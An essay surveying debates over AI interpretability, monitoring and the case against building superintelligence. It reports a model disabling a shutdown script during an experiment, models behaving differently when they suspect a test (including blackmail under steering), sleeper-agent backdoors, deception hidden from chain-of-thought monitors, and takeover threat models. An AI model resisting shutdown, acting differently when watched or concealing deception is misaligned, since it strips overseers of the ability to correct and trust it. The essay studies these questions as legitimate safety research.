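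Earlier models rarely did anything that looked like scheming, so researchers mostly had to build general tools and hope they would be useful later. By 2025, researchers could study evaluation awareness or reward hacking in models that people were using.

The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help prepare for artificial general intelligence, such as stopping future models from acting differently during tests. It then picks a proxy task that can be measured on a present-day model and should track progress towards the goal. In this example, the task might be to take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to suppress that effect. The team tries the simplest methods first, including black-box ones, and develops new ones only if those fail.

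In one investigation, the team found a likely explanation for a model's behaviour without needing to examine its activations. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team says it no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

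Its main example of successful work on a model's internals is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware that it was being tested. According to figures Henry takes from Anthropic's report on the model, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. When researchers steered it away from that suspicion, it misbehaved in 0 to 5% of the scenarios under most versions of the steering, and in 8 or 9% at most. Steering in random directions had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the model misbehaved simply because steering had damaged it.

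The steering required very little understanding. The best method took the difference between the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts, one about a test and one about a real situation, and subtracted it. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, said that the long effort to understand models almost completely had been basically useless here. (He put it more rudely.)

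Here a partial tool added information, since the behavioural test alone had given a figure of zero. But it didn't expose a schemer. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which had done so about 11% of the time. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

### Anthropic's change of strategy

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team had focused on a long-term plan to reverse-engineer models completely, but over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does basic science, but now studies how models think and generalise at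 several levels of abstraction, not only through their smallest parts.

Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better. But Lindsey gives this difficulty less weight than new demands, mainly the expected weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring and the need to investigate real incidents and explain their causes to the public.

The change came a year after Google DeepMind's and had a somewhat different emphasis. Nanda's team concluded that researchers who are good at working with model internals should look for the most useful problems, whether or not the solution involves interpretability. In the update, Lindsey says that safety work needs interpretability more than before because the alternatives may be getting worse. Both teams still ended up working on partial tools for current problems.

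Anthropic already builds monitors for its working systems from tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That assessment comes from a company whose chief executive had hoped for an "MRI for AI", and it is close to what Nanda had argued 19 months earlier. However, Lindsey was judging the tools as they stood in December 2026, while Nanda was forecasting how good they could ever become.

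If chain-of-thought monitoring gets worse, the black-box layer will miss more, and a supplementary white-box layer may have to become the main one whether or not it is ready. In the earlier example, two independent monitors that each missed 10% of cases together let 1% through. If the chain-of-thought monitor came to miss 60%, the pair would let 6% through. To get back to 1%, the white-box monitor would have to miss fewer than 2% of cases.

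### Whether short-term results crowd out understanding

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that this kind of work can be judged by whether it taught anybody something about how the model works, or by whether it improved a chosen result, such as the rate at which a monitor catches deception. Pragmatic interpretability is meant to do both, but he expects the second to become the main standard, because a higher score is much easier to recognise as progress.

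Interpretability also takes more work than the methods it competes with. A researcher has to extract activations, train tools on them and work out what the results mean, and then has to outperform someone who simply wrote a better prompt. Only projects that do so survive, whether or not they explain anything. Yogesh considers natural language autoencoders an example of this problem. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description, so the tool doesn't explain the mechanism. It might not be a safe monitor either, since it can describe thoughts the model never had. He thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the result.

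*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had already answered part of this objection by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. In another, researchers claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing the direction will make the model comply, which anyone with access to the model can check. An explanation that makes no testable prediction may be satisfying without being true. The paper also allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a task that shows whether the discovery is real.

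This is a good reply to the claim that measurable tasks have nothing to do with understanding, but a weaker one to the worry about which projects get done, because a two-week limit favours ideas that produce something quickly. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, while considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that people now worried about.

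The steering of Sonnet 4.5 partly supports each side. It's the pragmatists' favourite success, but Lindsey's team didn't begin with a proxy task. They steered the model towards thinking it was in real use to see what would happen, and it resorted to blackmail more often. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. Aiming directly at the final number would have been a mistake here, since searching for whatever steering produced the most misbehaviour would teach a researcher little about how the model normally behaves. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can be less disciplined because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find, but most researchers have no such access.

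The ambitious programme may also be more feasible than either change of strategy suggests. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped find some of the early evidence for superposition in 2019, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread that evidence, and that most neurons in modern models have understandable functions. In his account, a neuron usually branches out from one idea to related ones. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about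 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

If he is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons without first training an imperfect autoencoder to untangle them, and one of Nanda's reasons for pessimism would be much weaker. Other experts are not convinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The two figures measure different things, because someone could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce a decision.

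Cammarata's own figures also leave about 2–4% of neurons still unexplained. In a model with a million neurons, that would be 20,000 to 40,000, and a researcher would have to explain what they do before certifying the model as free of deception.

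## The case that interpretability is the wrong tool for control

Amodei, Nanda and Lindsey have different hopes for interpretability, but all three want capable people to work on it. Some critics think most of those people should work on something else.

### Segerie's case for other methods

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) rejected nearly all the theories of impact that Nanda had collected the year before. Segerie taught AI safety courses and had steered many students towards interpretability, which he had come to regret. He thought it might do harm, but his main complaint was that some other method would probably work better for almost anything people wanted from interpretability.

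Segerie doubted that interpretability would help predict what future models will be able to do. At a certain point in training, language models quite suddenly learn to continue a sequence they have already seen. Researchers traced this ability to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. But anyone could see the jump by testing the model on repeated random sequences during training, so Segerie didn't think interpretability had predicted anything. He also doubted that it would help set standards for AI companies. A paper he cited listed 50 statements about what developers should do, none of which mentioned interpretability, and he thought ordinary tests of dangerous abilities would be enough.

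Detecting deception was the use of interpretability that people cared about most, and Segerie thought it was out of reach. Listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones could fail, because a feature that responds to guns might only help a system recognise weapons, and a harmful plan could consist entirely of harmless-looking parts. He also quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, and still take the chance when it comes. Researchers who scanned it for deceptive thoughts before then would find none.

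Segerie also worried that interpretability attracted too many newcomers. At ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Someone who had run the programme replied that the projects existed to teach engineering and teamwork. Segerie wanted more people to work on governance, on tests of dangerous abilities and on keeping models' reasoning readable. He thought there was about a 60% chance that the first models near human level would have to do their complicated thinking in English, which seemed to him much easier to read than activations.

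### Breakthroughs and unforeseen uses

The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented on Segerie's post that this was the wrong way to judge new science. Before anyone knew what electricity was, nobody could have listed its applications, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thought interpretability was the most promising route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this alone was enough to recommend it. But he agreed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

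Segerie replied in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that Ngo's argument "proves too much", and that people can only compare research programmes by looking at the particular difficulties of each. He's right that the possibility of a breakthrough can't show that interpretability deserves more people than another field. But Ngo also fairly complained that much of the post took the form "I don't see how this would help", when nobody will see how until somebody invents the technique.

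Two later developments favour Ngo. Segerie had written that people learn from game-playing programs by watching them play, and that researchers who looked inside AlphaZero had found no new chess ideas. Another team then found some and taught them to skilled players. Segerie acknowledged this when he reviewed his post around the end of 2024, although he thought the work was closer to a very detailed study of behaviour. The second development is the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text and wasn't among the half a dozen forms of successful interpretability that Segerie had considered.

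Hubinger also disagreed with the conclusion Segerie drew from his work. He wrote in the same comments that detecting deception was even harder without interpretability, and he was particularly sceptical about monitoring the chain of thought, because a model doesn't have to write its deception down. His doubts look better founded now than in 2023. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Chain-of-thought monitoring, Segerie's favourite alternative, still takes fewer resources than interpretability, but it may not stay effective for long.

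Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that several of the objections would count against almost any technical work on building aligned models. Segerie agreed that he considered most alignment research less important than governance, and said he had picked interpretability as a narrow target on which to practise his writing. Someone who thinks technical safety research is worthwhile can therefore accept many of his points and still think interpretability is a good form of it.

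### Bushnaq's argument that networks are simpler than they look

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, publicly debated Segerie in September 2023, and Mateusz, the moderator, published a transcript. Bushnaq conceded that most published interpretability was very bad and that it had basically no practical use yet. He could think of only one model that researchers had probably reverse-engineered correctly, a small one that learned modular addition.

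But he blamed researchers' method of asking what each neuron did, which he compared to studying a laptop's processor by looking for the Safari transistor. Someone who first translated the transistors' activity into program code would find a browser, an operating system and other programs, and could study them one at a time.

Bushnaq had a mathematical reason to expect that neural networks contain something like this code. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. A polynomial with that many adjustable numbers could fit the training data and still be useless on new text, because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 does work on new text, so Bushnaq concluded that it must be using an algorithm with a much shorter description than its weights.

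The details involve a formula called the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. It rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters (a network's weights are its parameters):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, L is the probability the model assigns to the data, and a lower score is better. Neural networks do much better on new data than this formula suggests. Bushnaq explains this with singular learning theory, which takes into account that many different settings of the weights can do exactly the same thing.

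Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and fitting the data requires multiplying by 6. Any a and b with ab = 6 will work, such as (1, 6), (2, 3) or (4, 1.5). The network has two parameters but is only as complex as a network with one. With 1,000 data points, that lowers the complexity penalty from about 13.8 to about 6.9. Bushnaq thinks large networks have an enormous amount of this freedom to change parameters without changing the output.

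Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but he wasn't convinced, because a short description might still be impossible for humans to understand. This is a serious gap, and Bushnaq himself calls it a "leap of faith" to expect something that looks like a step-by-step algorithm. Segerie suggested that writing an understandable AI from scratch, with help from language models, would be easier than decoding an opaque one. Bushnaq replied that people had tried this for a long time without success, and that any AI clever enough to do it would already frighten him.

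### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone will find a readable description of an AI model. Their article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly and the whole does things that no part does alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule of air. Few psychologists try to explain behaviour neuron by neuron, and people often can't explain even their own small decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the one next to it.

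The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, which would be about a paragraph. That is less than a kilobyte, or roughly a billionth the size of the weights. If an explanation that short captured everything the model did, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A looser summary would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

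A paragraph is an unreasonably strict standard, though. Nobody can explain an operating system in a paragraph, but engineers can fix bugs in one because they can study the relevant part and look up the rest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a more realistic length in a comment on Segerie's post. He thought a full explanation would be at most about a thousand times shorter than the model, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. A team of people or AI systems could search a document that long for answers to particular questions, but nobody could read all of it and be sure that the parts weren't dangerous in combination.

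Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. One early method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, but some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In the language model BERT, researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished in a different set of texts. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the team's explanation worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

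These failures are good reason not to trust an explanation just because it looks convincing. They are weaker evidence that no explanation exists, since in several cases researchers found the mistake by running a better test.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, discusses another argument from the history of AI, Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that simple systems with more computing power keep beating systems that people design around their own knowledge. Simple systems with more computing power might also beat improvements based on interpretability. Potts replies that studying a model closely can remove an obstacle to scaling without building in any human knowledge. For example, researchers found limits in how early transformers kept track of word order, and the replacements they developed helped make today's very long inputs possible. This is a good answer,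 but it counts almost any careful study of a model as interpretability, and the improvement made models more capable rather than easier to control.

### The top-down alternative

Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, which studies representations, or patterns of activity across many neurons, rather than single neurons or circuits. For example, a researcher might record a model's activations on many pairs of prompts, one asking for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. That direction can serve as both a probe and a steering vector, and the researcher doesn't need to know which neurons produce the pattern or how. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. They add that Amodei's "MRI for AI" may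 turn out to be a top-down tool, since an MRI scan also shows which areas of the brain are active without tracing a thought from neuron to neuron.

Other interpretability researchers also use probes and steering vectors. The argument from complexity therefore applies to full reverse-engineering, but not to most of interpretability-based control. Even the evidence about sparse autoencoders partly supports the other tools, because the simple baseline that beat the autoencoders was a probe. Greenblatt had made a similar distinction in his comment on Segerie's post. He thought mechanistic interpretability had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, while top-down methods could be useful without that.

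Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about unusual cases also applies to probes, which are among the tools they prefer. A probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, a more drastic compression than any paragraph. This compression is acceptable because a probe only has to measure something, not explain it. But a direction that separates ordinary honest answers from ordinary dishonest ones may fail on an unusual case, just as the BERT neuron's apparent meaning vanished on new texts.

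Recent work also makes individual neurons look more useful than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons in openly available models could steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons also generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but a classifier trained on labelled examples, which is a simpler top-down tool, usually did better still. Studying small parts of a model can therefore be useful, though less so for detection when labelled examples are available.

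### Arguments that no tool could work

Some critics think that an AI agent in a complicated world is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. These critics think there is no such shortcut for an AI agent, much as there is none for an ecosystem, because each action changes the surroundings that the agent responds to next. If they are right, studying the agent's internals won't reveal in advance exactly what it will do, however good the tools become.

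This is a problem for Amodei's hope of working out how a model would behave in situations nobody can stage. It is less of a problem for monitoring, because a monitor reads the activations while the model runs and doesn't need to predict behaviour without running it. It is also a problem for behavioural testing, since testers can't run a model in every environment it will encounter.

People can sometimes prove things about a process they can't predict. Suppose nobody can work out a program's billionth output without running it, but the program's last step always doubles a whole number. The billionth output must then be even. A safety guarantee could work like this if a model contained a simple step that ruled out a particular harm, but nobody has found such a step for anything as broad as deception.

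The other argument comes from cryptography. A program can store a scrambled version of a password and misbehave only when someone enters the password. An inspector who reads the whole program will see that it checks for a password, but can't feasibly work out what the password is. More elaborate constructions can hide even the check. Neural networks can encode such programs, so no method of inspection is guaranteed to find hidden behaviour in every possible network.

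*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, an essay written in reply to Segerie, accepts that a model perhaps the size of GPT-3 could in principle hide deception from any friendly AI that would fit in the universe. But that doesn't mean training tends to produce such a model. Similarly, no general method can verify every program, yet engineers do verify important software, including versions of operating-system kernels.

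Ordinary training probably won't produce password-like tricks. It improves the weights in small steps, and an almost correct password check is no more useful than none, so there is no gradual path to a correct one. This argument is less reassuring if someone deliberately plants a backdoor, or if a very capable model sets out to use cryptography itself.

Training can also conceal things in cruder ways. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appeared to hide it instead. Some of the methods seemed to work rather like a backdoor. Examining neurons helped to show what had happened, so concealment that comes from ordinary training isn't necessarily hard to detect.

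Like Bushnaq's argument, the essay's reply depends on trained networks being much simpler than they could be. In the comments, the essay's author cited modular addition, where a measure from singular learning theory closely matched the algorithm's known complexity. A commenter thought similar measurements on larger networks were promising but not yet robust.

The essay's task is also fairly easy, because it can defeat a blanket objection just by describing plausible circumstances in which interpretability would work. The essay rates none of them as more than 50% likely. In one, large-scale and small-scale processes in a model are mostly separate. Engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge without knowing how the atoms in the steel are arranged, and perhaps researchers could likewise recognise deception without understanding every small circuit. If only a few large-scale processes were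 active at each token, checking all of them might take few resources.

He took the objection about time most seriously. He thought extremely powerful AI would very likely arrive before researchers had even messy, speculative tools for tracking deception by examining a model's internals. Such tools now exist, which weakens that version of the objection, but it is still just as uncertain whether reliable ones will arrive in time.

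### Segerie's reassessment and the evidence since

When Segerie reviewed his post, he marked how well each claim had held up. He decided that "out of reach" was a little too strong, and that he should have said auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, as had Anthropic's simple probes for sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

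Potts, who counts interpretability among his favourite research areas, found much the same gap in August 2025. His example is the ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. Ho had imagined better tools finding the cause of that flattery. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts writes that he would have been convinced of interpretability's value for safety if interpretability had played a meaningful part in the response.

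The gap between interpretability and other methods has narrowed since 2023, and Segerie's general rule that other methods do better no longer fits every task. Researchers have steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting that it was being tested, and have translated the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text. Both techniques revealed something that the models' outputs alone had not. Segerie also wrote in 2023 that no leading model was publicly known to use interpretability in production, but Anthropic now runs monitors based on it, according to Lindsey.

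Segerie's point about models that have not yet thought of deceiving anyone is as strong as ever, because tools that read activations can only find what is active at the time. He gives the example of training a sparse autoencoder on a sleeper agent, using text that never includes the trigger. He expects that no deception feature would appear, and that the model would still misbehave once the trigger appeared. To catch this, researchers would have to find the trigger first or recognise the dormant mechanism in the weights.

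Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would pay large, varied teams of people and AI systems to provoke it into misbehaving, and would rely mainly on their findings in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, partly to prepare for when behavioural tests start to fail. Models now often recognise when they are being tested, so these tests may already be failing.

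## The case for not building advanced AI until it is understood

Potts would respond to weak tools by paying for more testing and research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think nobody should build a superintelligence until people understand AI far better than they do now, because it would very likely kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, listed his reasons in 2022, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) is a revised version of that list. He and Soares later made the case to general readers in the bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a long online supplement. In *The Problem*, a MIRI statement, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) call human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding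 or methods.

### Why ignorance might be fatal

The argument starts from the premise, which Amodei also accepts, that developers grow their models and don't know how the results work. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares a developer to someone who has watered and weeded a tomato plant but has no idea how it works. Gardeners manage well without knowing this, so the argument needs a further reason not to build advanced AI.

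Yudkowsky adds that training only shapes what a model does in situations like those it was trained on. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that nobody has a general way to give a model a particular aim, or to check that it has one. His example is human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who wanted other things and invented contraception. This is only one case, and AI developers, unlike natural selection, can examine what they have made and change the training. Still, natural selection did consistently reward one thing and produce minds that pursue another.

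The last step in the argument is that nobody could correct the mistake. Scientists usually try something, fail and try again, but if a superintelligence with the wrong aims killed everyone, there would be no second attempt. Yudkowsky says practically all of the danger comes from this. He thinks ordinary human scientists could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that with a textbook from a century in the future they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

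People who are less certain can still accept the conclusion. The sympathetic *Book Review* says only that everyone would probably die, but still considers it highly unwise to build superintelligence under anything like current conditions. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that 10% is a reasonable number to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, although he has also put the risk above 50%. Even 10% is far more risk than anyone would accept from a nuclear power station.

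### Detecting a problem without being able to fix it

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that even if a scan showed that a moderately powerful model was planning to kill people, this wouldn't tell anyone how to build a very powerful model without such plans. If DeepMind refused to run the model, he writes, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world two years later, and interpretability would only have let humanity die "with more dignity". The phrase recalls his earlier post of 1 April 2022, which announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

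In the book's supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* develops the point by comparing AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. When critics said the hull would fail, OceanGate pointed to the sensors that monitored it. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate recognised this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives, then imploded in June 2023 and killed everyone aboard. OceanGate had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls that it could use to judge which sensor readings were dangerous.

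But OceanGate only had to stop diving, which didn't require knowing how to repair the hull. A developer can likewise decline to run a model that fails a scan, which is the second chance Nanda described. This works only if the developer believes the warning and every other developer who could build such a model stops too. The argument therefore depends as much on competition as on science. A submersible company can keep its passengers alive by being cautious, but on Yudkowsky's account an AI company's caution can't protect its own staff if other developers go ahead.

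Developers might also get rid of the warning instead of the problem. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also from the supplement, imagines a young model that openly tells its developers it will betray them when it matures. The company decides that alarmist writing must have contaminated the training data, and trains the model to stop saying such things. (Yudkowsky has a similar worry about training a model against a detector of bad thoughts.)

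The same page criticises the plan of having AI systems do the safety research, which was one of Nanda's three options. Developers could keep rejecting a model's proposals until it produced one so complicated that they couldn't find the flaws. If they were very lucky, they might read the model's thoughts and catch it working out which parts of a plan its operators were least likely to understand. They would then know not to trust it with the research, but they still wouldn't have a working plan.

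### What interpretability could still achieve

Yudkowsky and Soares call themselves fans of interpretability. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they say they told a major foundation a decade earlier to spend a billion dollars on the field if it could find a way to, and that they would give the same advice today.

Yudkowsky applauded a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab. A small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, had answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the model's most active parts were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. But Yudkowsky also said that anybody could have fixed the same fault in a five-line computer program.

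The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have said exactly what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares think that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure. They also guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to being able to tackle the big problems. That range spans a factor of 100, and the guess predates natural language autoencoders, so it mainly shows that they think the field has a very long way to go.

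On this view, interpretability can't make it safe to build superintelligence soon, but it can explain particular faults and sometimes remove them. It can also give people evidence that a model is dangerous, which might persuade a government to act. Over a much longer period, it could help turn AI into a mature science, although Soares worries that publishing the findings could also help people build more capable models.

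### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 a broad coalition backed this position, or something close to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the statement appeared. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from Ekō, another group that ran the same petition.

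The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, launched it on 22 October. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces. Most of the famous signatories have no expertise in how AI models work. Their support shows that the idea has political appeal, but adds little to the technical argument.

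The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since a person can want more regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

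The statement leaves a good deal undefined. It describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement says "most". A system that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks and was useless at the rest would count under the announcement's definition but not the statement's. The statement also doesn't specify which scientists have to agree, how many, or who decides that they have.

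The signatories describe the proposal differently. Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence, but Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control, in which case nobody could ever meet that requirement.

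A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would prohibit superintelligence permanently, rather than only until it is understood (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). However good interpretability became, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone in the United States could legally build superintelligence.

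### How much understanding would be enough

The statement doesn't mention interpretability, so scientists could reach a consensus on other grounds, such as a mathematical proof. But they would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not merely that somebody could, so they would have to trust the developers as well as the methods. The statement also requires that superintelligence be built "controllably". Yudkowsky distinguishes an AI that wants what humanity would want, and can be left to act alone, from one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The first might be safe without being controllable, so the statement appears to exclude it.

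In Hardin's announcement, Bengio wants scientists to work out how to build AI that cannot hurt anyone, either by pursuing the wrong aims or by serving people with bad ones. Understanding a model can't guarantee this, because people can do harm with machines they understand completely. Yudkowsky asks for much less in *AGI Ruin*, where he says he would accept an AI that did some enormously useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to that level of risk, and that reducing the risk below 5% would take only slightly more effort.

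How much risk is acceptable also depends on how often people take it. Suppose each new generation of AI carried an independent 10% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through ten generations without a disaster would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a risk of 0.1% per generation, it would be about 99%.

Someone would still have to establish that the risk was that low. The supplement's description of a mature field, in which experts could say exactly what will change as an AI gets a little smarter, suggests a possible test. Before developers trained a new model, researchers could publish predictions of how its aims would differ from those of the last one, then check them. Correct predictions across several generations would be better grounds for consensus than a large catalogue of features, but they would still concern models too weak to take over.

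A developer's or investor's word that AI is understood wouldn't be enough. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's opaque reasoning. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. This is a good reason to insist on broad consensus, even if nobody has defined what would count as broad.

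### The claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable in principle

Yudkowsky thinks people could eventually build a safe superintelligence. Remmelt, in private messages from November 2022 that he later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no inspection of an AI system could keep AGI safe in the long run. If Remmelt is right, a prohibition should be permanent.

Remmelt gives 14 reasons, many of them taken from a researcher called Forrest. The central one is that danger comes from a system's effects on the world, which researchers can't find by looking inside it. Like the critics who call AI agents computationally irreducible, he stresses that a system keeps changing the surroundings it responds to, so tiny differences can grow until nobody can predict the result. He compares this to studying the liver. Students first learn that it filters toxins, then discover more and more functions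 that depend on other organs and on what the body is doing, and no specialist could list them all.

He thinks the long-run danger is a kind of natural selection, which he calls substrate-needs convergence. Some parts of AI systems will happen to affect the world in ways that help those parts survive and spread, and they will become more common whatever their designers intended. Machines need very different conditions from living things, so he expects this process to eventually make the Earth lethal to people.

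Forrest adds that any safety method has to sense what is happening, model the AI, predict what it will do, compare that with some standard of safety, signal the result, and constrain the AI. He thinks nobody can do any of these six things completely enough.

The weak point is the assumption that nobody can control a system that nobody can predict. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. Control is also possible for an object that doubles its distance from a safe point every second, even though any forecast error doubles too. If an observer can measure the object's position to within 0.1 metres and give it a push that takes effect one second later, a push that cancels twice the measured distance leaves the object within 0.2 metres of the safe point. The observer can repeat this every second for years without knowing where the object would have gone on its own.

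Delay, which is on Remmelt's list, can ruin this kind of control. If each push took ten seconds to arrive, the 0.1-metre error would double ten times, to about 102 metres. Controlling an advanced AI would be harder still, because nobody knows which quantity to measure and the AI might try to mislead the observer. These difficulties are serious, but they don't prove that control is impossible.

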